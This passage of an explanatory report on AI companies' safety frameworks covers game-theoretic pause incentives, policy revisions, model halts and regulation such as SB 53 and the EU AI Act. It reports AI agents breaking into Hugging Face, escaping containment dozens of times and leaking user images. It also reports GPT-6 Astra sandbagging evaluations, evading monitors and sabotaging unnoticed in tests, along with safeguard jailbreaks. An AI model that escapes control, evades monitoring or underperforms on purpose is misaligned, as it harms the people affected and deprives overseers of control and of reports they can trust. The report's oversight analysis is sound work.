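This works only if Alpha can see what Beta is doing. Suppose Beta pretends to stop, and Alpha catches it with probability *p*. If Alpha catches it, both race and Beta gets 1. Otherwise Beta gets 4. On average, cheating gives Beta *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4, or 4 − 3*p*. Stopping gives Beta 3, so cheating is worse for Beta only if *p* is more than one third. If racing ahead alone were worth 10 instead of 4, Alpha would have to catch Beta more than seven times out of nine. Inspections must therefore improve as a lead becomes more valuable. In July 2026, company employees asked the US government to support the development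 of tools for such inspections.

Alpha also has to keep its promise. Once Beta has stopped, Alpha can get a payoff of 4 by continuing, and a company that writes its own policy can amend it to allow this. A conditional promise doesn't help either if each company waits for the other to stop first. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all supported the option of a pause, "with no company committing to move first".

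Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety argument. A single one that can't would release Anthropic from the promise, and this becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make the argument, the condition would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

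These payoffs can change, though. Amodei argues that good practices attract employees, and says he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. If such benefits raised Alpha's payoff for stopping alone from 0 to 2, Alpha would stop even if Beta continued. Investors may also object less than companies fear. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November 2026 after it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Neither example is strong evidence, since Amodei is defending his own strategy and share prices move for many reasons.

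### The review of July 2026

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a WBUR radio item carried by NPR Illinois on 7 July, reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". It was based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, whose grades appear in the comparison of scorecards above. The word "quietly" is unfair to Anthropic, which announced its rewrite, explained it and published a list of changes.

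The institute gathered public evidence and sent companies a 35-question survey on 20 April. The panel of reviewers included Russell and the AI researcher David Krueger. Reviewers graded only the areas that matched their expertise. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the area grades to get the overall grade.

The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines. Its full report attributes some of the strongest judgements to a single reviewer, including the claim that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) attributed that claim to the whole panel, and the institute's summary attributed it to "reviewers".

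The texts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies support the finding, but it is harder to assess for Google DeepMind and Meta. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also backslid. Yet in December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework still had conditions for halting development and deployment, and Meta still promised to stop in the cases it listed. Either both companies weakened their texts in the first half of 2026, or the reviewer judged them by a stricter standard.

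Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies now leave room for a release that their earlier rules would have blocked, but they don't show that either company plans one. Russell therefore overstated the change when he said, in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Axios pointed out that several panel members share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risks. A less worried panel might have considered the same revisions reasonable, but it would still have found that the promises had changed. The grades are weak evidence about the retreat, since Anthropic got a C+ overall both before and after its rewrite, and the highest grade of any company for its framework.

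All four accused companies had answered the institute's survey, but the only company reply in the Axios report came from Mistral. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. However, users can also remove controls. The reply also has no bearing on whether companies weakened their promises, because Mistral had not published a framework to weaken. Anthropic's explanation from February is the closest thing to a reply from the accused companies.

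### Revisions that made the rules stricter

Anthropic's February rewrite also added duties. For example, the company's Risk Reports must cover any internal models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In March, Anthropic published new rules that give employees more ways to report possible breaches of the policy and let them ask informally about a possible breach.

The rewrite also introduced a list of public safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company can change them, but says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic compared the two on its biological safeguards and declared the goal complete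 on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A company can achieve something useful under a non-binding promise, though here Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

Other companies have expanded their frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta with adding provisions on loss of control and more detail on how it identifies risks. These additions help because a company can't respond to a danger it never looks for. But they mostly expand what companies examine and report, while the weakened clauses are about when companies have to stop. At Anthropic in particular, outsiders now learn more about the risks but have less assurance that the company will halt because of them.

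### Is changing a promise the same as breaking it?

An Anthropic insider gives the company's side in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But the writer concedes that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Other companies could also revise their policies. METR compared three early frameworks and noted that companies might update all of them as they learned more about the risks.

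On this view, a company that expects to be unable to follow a rule should change it openly rather than wait and then break it. If every amendment counted as a breach, companies would have a reason to keep bad rules, or to promise as little as possible from the start.

Critics reply that a promise to stop matters mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and that nobody can safely rely on a promise the company can withdraw as that moment approaches. The timing of Anthropic's rewrite partly supports them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the policy two weeks later. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks from models with harmful goals and show how it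 had dealt with them, though it would not have automatically led to a pause.

It is also debatable whether Anthropic's old warning covered what it did in February. The company had said it might drop commitments if others weren't adhering to similar ones, but it was acting on a prediction. It acknowledged that no developer had yet paused while careless competitors carried on.

Anthropic's board can change the company's policy, so the February rewrite did not breach it, but a fair scorecard would list withdrawn promises separately from kept and broken ones. The Seoul commitments also let signatories change their approach if they explain why, but they make no exception for what competitors do. If a careless competitor was close behind and Anthropic responded by releasing a model whose risks it considered intolerable, it could be following its own policy and still be breaking its Seoul commitments.

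Companies could make changes to their safety commitments easier to trust by announcing them in advance. A weaker rule might apply only to models whose training begins several months after the announcement, so that no company could relax a rule for a model it was about to finish. Anthropic currently has to publish a revision only by the day it takes effect.

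## Has any company halted or held back a model?

Yes, but none of the halts that have ended lasted much longer than two months. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI paused some of its training and delayed GPT-6 Astra. Each company released a model of similar ability once it judged its own safeguards good enough. OpenAI delayed its model partly because of its frontier safety framework, but Anthropic's decision did not follow from its own framework.

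| Case | What stopped | For how long | What ended the halt | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Nothing | No halt | No halt | The framework led Anthropic to add safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Wide internal use | 24 hours | An internal review | Fear of damage to Anthropic's own systems |
| Mythos-class models, April to June 2026 | General release | Nine weeks | New safeguards | Anthropic's judgement, outside its framework |
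| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All customer access | Up to 19 days | The US government lifted its order | The government's order |
| OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | Some training | Two weeks | Tighter security and monitoring | A break-in by OpenAI's own agents |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, summer 2026 | That run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | The break-in and Astra's abilities |
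| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Some internal work and the release | Just under four weeks from the announcement to release | Stronger safeguards | Mainly the framework |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Release | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December | Anthropic's own decision |

### Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards and no delay

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required the third level of safeguards for any model it couldn't show to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic applied those safeguards and released the model. It did not report pausing training, internal use or release.

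Anthropic could do so because it had started preparing early. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the third level, but the company expected that a later one soon might, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It trained classifiers to block help with weapons and put more than 100 security controls in place. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. The weights are a very large file, so with this limit a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives security staff time to notice.

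Supporters of such frameworks can fairly call this a success, because Anthropic had promised to pause only if its safeguards were late, and they were on time. But that also means the case doesn't show whether the company would have paused if they had been late.

Anthropic had also once promised to define the fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, it released Opus 4 without a public definition, while announcing that the model did not need the fourth level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. So Anthropic kept to the policy in force on the day of release, but without a public definition of the fourth level, outsiders could not check its claim that Opus 4 didn't need it.

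OpenAI has handled its High threshold in much the same way. In June 2025, as its models approached that level in biology, it announced more safeguards and testing. Since February 2026, it has treated models as High in cybersecurity and strengthened its safeguards with each launch. It hasn't described any of these steps as a halt.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs of unusual ability and delayed wide use by its own staff for 24 hours to check whether the model might damage internal systems. The company had never done this before, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. The review went well, and staff began using an early version on 24 February, around the time Anthropic replaced its promise to pause.

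Further tests showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally, but it still published a 244-page report on it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out that this was the first time Anthropic had published such a report for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

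Access went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*, and they could use the model only for cybersecurity. Many later partners maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

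Anthropic made this decision alone. Ten days later, the scientists at the London dialogue asked for something very similar, but they wanted governments to help set the threshold.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company judged the chance of catastrophe to be low for the risks the policy does cover. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. It also concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, the only one that can lead to a promised delay. It was less confident of this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

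Anthropic therefore did more than it had promised, which counts in its favour and is a reason not to judge companies by their frameworks alone. But a company can lift a restriction at any time if no rule requires it, and outsiders could not have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if it had released the model.

The restriction also did not apply to internal use. Anthropic's staff had been working with the model for six weeks before the public heard about it, and the company reported that early internal versions took a few problematic actions. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that the company's methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems, a danger that withholding the model from customers did not address.

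### From a restricted model to a public one in nine weeks

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with Mythos-level abilities, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with April, when the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it now felt more confident in its safeguards.

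The main new safeguard redirects flagged requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user of the switch. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also flag harmless questions, but it expected them to be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted cyber defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cyber safeguards.

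The evidence for these safeguards was good but incomplete. Outsiders paid to look for weaknesses found no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such tricks and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch.

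Anthropic's view of the risk from biology changed within two months, which is a good reason to be careful with its earlier reassurance. In April, it thought a general release of Mythos Preview would leave the risk from new weapons low. By June, it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, partly because its models had become better at real laboratory science. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. The two judgements concern different models, so both can be right.

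Nine weeks gave browser and operating system makers a real head start, but it was probably too short for many organisations with old equipment. Those organisations had to rely on Fable 5's safeguards, because its underlying model was at least as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld.

### The US government forces a withdrawal

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

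The US government's order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code that exploited one of them.

Anthropic objected that this was far too little to justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the other models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were fair, the withdrawal did little for security. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the government published no comparable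 evidence for its side.

Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding work. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted its controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and received nothing formal in return.

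*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic held that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair legal process based on technical facts. The episode also showed that a company can switch off a widely used model almost immediately if it runs the model on computers it controls, so the obstacle to a halt is not technical.

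### What OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026

OpenAI stopped more kinds of work than Anthropic did, for two overlapping reasons. In July it disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August it warned that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might be at the Critical level.

The break-in led to the first halts. OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume gradually as it made each part safer. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI confirmed this on 18 August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some of the paused training was for Astra, while the larger runs that it held back for longer were for future versions.

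OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. At the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It has not published the date the large run stopped, so outsiders know only that the halt lasted at least ten days.

Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI separately paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Eleven days later, a significant number of the paused tasks were still on hold, although some training and testing of the model had continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed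 the government voluntarily.

Under the new rules, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, starting with detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every step. If the system raises its most serious type of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers, which suggests the company wanted more than good publicity.

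### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

The table compares the main requirements that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets for a model like Astra with the company's actions.

| Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's actions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level | Announced stricter controls on 7 August and paused only the Astra work that did not meet them |
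| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently during development | Added isolation, monitoring and alignment training, then restarted the large run on 28 August |
| Make the case for the safeguards robust to any ability the model has to undermine them | Found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring in adversarial tests, and released it with several other safeguards |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical, as the company expected to do | Was still planning the update on 18 August, and confirmed the rating on 1 September |
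| Publish test results and the reasons for a major release | Published a system card with the release on 3 September |

OpenAI complied with the first rule if the rule is read generously, because it began listing the necessary safeguards on the day it announced its concern. A stricter reading would have required it to stop all development of Astra until the standard was complete. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the previous weeks, so some work probably continued while staff were still writing parts of the standard.

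The more serious problem is that OpenAI had left this standard unwritten since at least April 2025, so it had to decide how much safety was enough while a valuable model was waiting for release. The framework update would have been the natural place to set the standard. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make that update, so missing it wasn't a clear breach, but the delay removed much of the benefit of deciding before a release was at stake.

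The third row is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble. In tests that pushed it to evade those monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI replied that testers had told the model to hide in most of these cases, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. Good behaviour is a reasonable argument for release, but it is a weaker reply to a finding about monitoring, because monitoring is supposed to help when the model behaves badly.

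### Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra broadly two days after confirming its Critical rating, when there was already strong evidence that the model was dangerous. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In another test involving 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found two more that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

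OpenAI's case for release rested on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. Requests that Astra didn't refuse still had to get past separate classifiers and monitoring of suspicious accounts. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, with access for more defenders to follow. To check for a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

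These figures suggest real progress, especially on the last problem. But OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself, as its framework allows.

Three months later, on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. It concluded that this supported the Critical rating. The models had advantages that a real attacker might lack, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result indicates how dangerous they would be in the hands of someone who stole them or got past those safeguards, but not how hard either would be.

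The release may have been the right decision. Withholding Astra would also have kept it from people repairing software, and other companies were developing similar abilities. A four-week delay that produces better safeguards may be more useful than a longer one that produces nothing. Still, the scientists in Beijing wanted no system to have this ability, and OpenAI made it available to the public behind safeguards within days of confirming that Astra had it.

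### Other halts and restrictions in 2026

Governments also restricted a product for reasons unrelated to any framework. In January, Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned xAI's Grok after users made sexualised images of women and children with it, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026). Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced three million such images within days. The harm was serious and had already happened, but most frameworks do not cover this kind of capability, so even a company that followed its framework perfectly might not have prevented it.

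Anthropic's delay of its next model may prove more significant, especially if the company also carries out the 14-day wait it plans to try before using a stronger model to build the next one. That wait would be longer than the one-day review before staff began using Mythos Preview, and it would apply to internal use, which most of the earlier restrictions did not cover. Neither wait was complete by early December, so it is too soon to tell whether Anthropic will keep to them or what it will do if its tests find a problem.

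### Models released before their safety reports

Some companies have released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its first model card, a short report on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said this was because the version was experimental, which is a weak excuse, since the public could already use it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no system card for it, saying it was not a frontier model.

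Google and xAI may have finished their tests before release and taken longer to write them up, so the late reports don't prove that they skipped testing. But outsiders could not check this before the models were released, and a company that finds something alarming while writing a late report has already released the model.

Publishing a report on time only partly solves the problem. OpenAI released its system card for Astra on the same day as the model, so independent experts could not question it beforehand, and OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests on 22 September. A report can also be on time but omit something the company promised to include. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project alleges this about OpenAI's recent releases.

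## Do laws and outside inspectors make companies keep their word?

Laws and outside inspectors have only partly made companies keep their word so far. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. Since August, the European Commission has been able to enforce similar duties and can take a model off the EU market. But by early December no authority had publicly found that a company had broken its framework, and California lets each company decide what its framework promises. Outside inspectors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and can publish what they find, but they can't stop the companies from acting.

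### How California turns promises into duties

Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own safety framework. For example, a company's framework might say that outside biologists will test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make weapons. If the company released a model without those tests, the state could now sue, whereas before 2026 the company would have faced little more than criticism. But if the framework said only that the company "may" invite outside biologists, skipping the tests would not break a commitment.

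The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with reasons;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk;
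- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about how well it follows its framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A California State Assembly analysis lists the ways this could happen, including a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

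Companies still choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The law requires their frameworks to cover these subjects but sets no minimum standard for them. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which the law firm O'Melveny puts at up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company might well accept that cost to launch a valuable model on time, so bad publicity and the risk of what a lawsuit might uncover probably deter companies more than the penalties do.

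The duty to report incidents has a large gap. When a company loses control of a model, the law counts this as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in didn't count on that ground. Presumably neither did a second incident in which, according to KQED, a different unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A company could therefore lose control of its agents repeatedly without clearly having to tell the state.

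### Europe sets a standard, and New York follows California

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU. If a general-purpose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

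Signatories have less freedom than they do in California. They must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). They must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks before selling it in the EU, and in most cases they must have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They also promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement first, but a regulator with access to the evidence can disagree.

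New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to SB 53, and the final version does not include the prohibition.

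| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who writes the safety rules | The company | The company | The company, to a standard in the code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
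| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new state oversight office | The European Commission |
| Power to order a halt | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |

Only the EU's law includes a direct power to halt a model, and that power covers the model's availability in Europe. The Commission couldn't use a recall to stop a company in San Francisco from training the next model or letting its own engineers use it, which is the kind of halt that matters most for automated AI research. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but not under any of these laws. None of the laws contains the shared thresholds for cyberattack abilities that the scientists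 in London wanted in a legal compact.

### Did OpenAI release Astra without a promised assessment?

The Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. It pointed to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. No authority has publicly confirmed the allegation.

The group relies on the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to meet the Californian law. The framework names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes tiers of increasing risk, with safeguards that depend on the danger. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards gives a tier for any of the four risks.

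The promise is looser than the allegation suggests. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch. It doesn't clearly promise to publish the tier. Still, checking whether OpenAI followed the framework requires either the tier or enough detail to work it out. That is possible for some of Astra's risks.

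| Risk | What OpenAI published about Astra | The tier a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Rated Critical under its older Preparedness Framework | 3, since the two definitions are very similar |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Treated as High for biology and chemistry | Probably 2, for the same reason |
| Harmful manipulation | No tier | None; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" |
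| Loss of control | Tests of alignment and of how well monitoring works | Unclear |

The allegation is strongest on loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if its work is broadly equivalent to a human expert's on complex tasks and it can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors, mostly when testers told it to. A tier would record a judgement on whether evading monitors sometimes counts as doing so reliably. OpenAI updated the card on three dates in September, and its list of changes doesn't mention risk tiers.

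OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. It could add that it describes the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except for the risk of self-improvement, and that the card contains a great deal of evidence on the subject. Those are reasonable points about how much the public learned, but they do less to show that OpenAI carried out the assessment its own document describes. If a court agreed with The Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, the fines could reach $3 million.

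The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model itself. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company's tests suggested it couldn't do. OpenAI admitted that its wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

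The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In September it announced one into OpenAI, and it has since sued the company, but over a different matter.

### California sues over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

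About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state says OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the figures are right, the public record that researchers use to judge the company was missing about two-thirds of the cases. That doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI misled anyone, since some of the incidents may have been minor and the company had no general duty to publish them.

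These are all one side's claims. In August, OpenAI acknowledged the break-in but said that the incident hadn't affected its customers' data or its products, and that it was strengthening its safeguards. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

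The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted eighty incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, as California courts have sometimes done. The state also wants the company to give up profits from any unlawful conduct.

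For anyone who wants a halt, the most important remedy is the court order that the state seeks against unsafe practices. A judge who accepted the state's case could forbid OpenAI to test dangerous models without better containment, which could delay a model long before release. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a regulator that power, so it would come from much older laws that don't mention AI.

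### When is a safety promise a statement to consumers?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could use an older law in a similar way. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Six companies had signed their voluntary accord with Trump the day before. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the agency had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October. The FTC hasn't found that either company did anything wrong.

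Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) uses words like "sandboxed" as its main example. An engineer who uses the word in an internal note is not advertising. But if a salesperson tells a bank that the company's agents run in isolated environments, and the bank buys the product partly for that reason, a false claim could be deceptive under Section 5.

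A safety framework lies somewhere between these two cases. Most people who pay for a chatbot have never read one, and the company's lawyer could argue that it didn't affect their choice. Businesses that buy AI for sensitive work are more likely to have read it. Privacy policies are a helpful precedent. Few customers read them, and no general federal law required most companies to have one, but for more than two decades the FTC has acted against companies that broke their published policies.

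Some promises would be easier to enforce than others. If a company said it had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons when it hadn't, that would be a false statement of fact. A promise to release a model only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk would be harder to enforce, because whether the company kept it is largely a matter of opinion. It would also be hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly changed a policy and then followed the new one, as Anthropic did in February 2026, unless it had never intended to keep the original promise.

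A practice can also be unfair even if the company promised nothing. The FTC would have to show that the practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. General worry about future AI wouldn't be enough, but Brinsa points to more concrete harm. OpenAI's agents took 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users and sent them to public image-hosting sites. A Claude model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic says its standard safeguards, which were reduced or absent in the tests, would have blocked its models' actions. That is reassuring for customers who use the finished product, but those safeguards didn't protect the owners of the 15 systems during testing.

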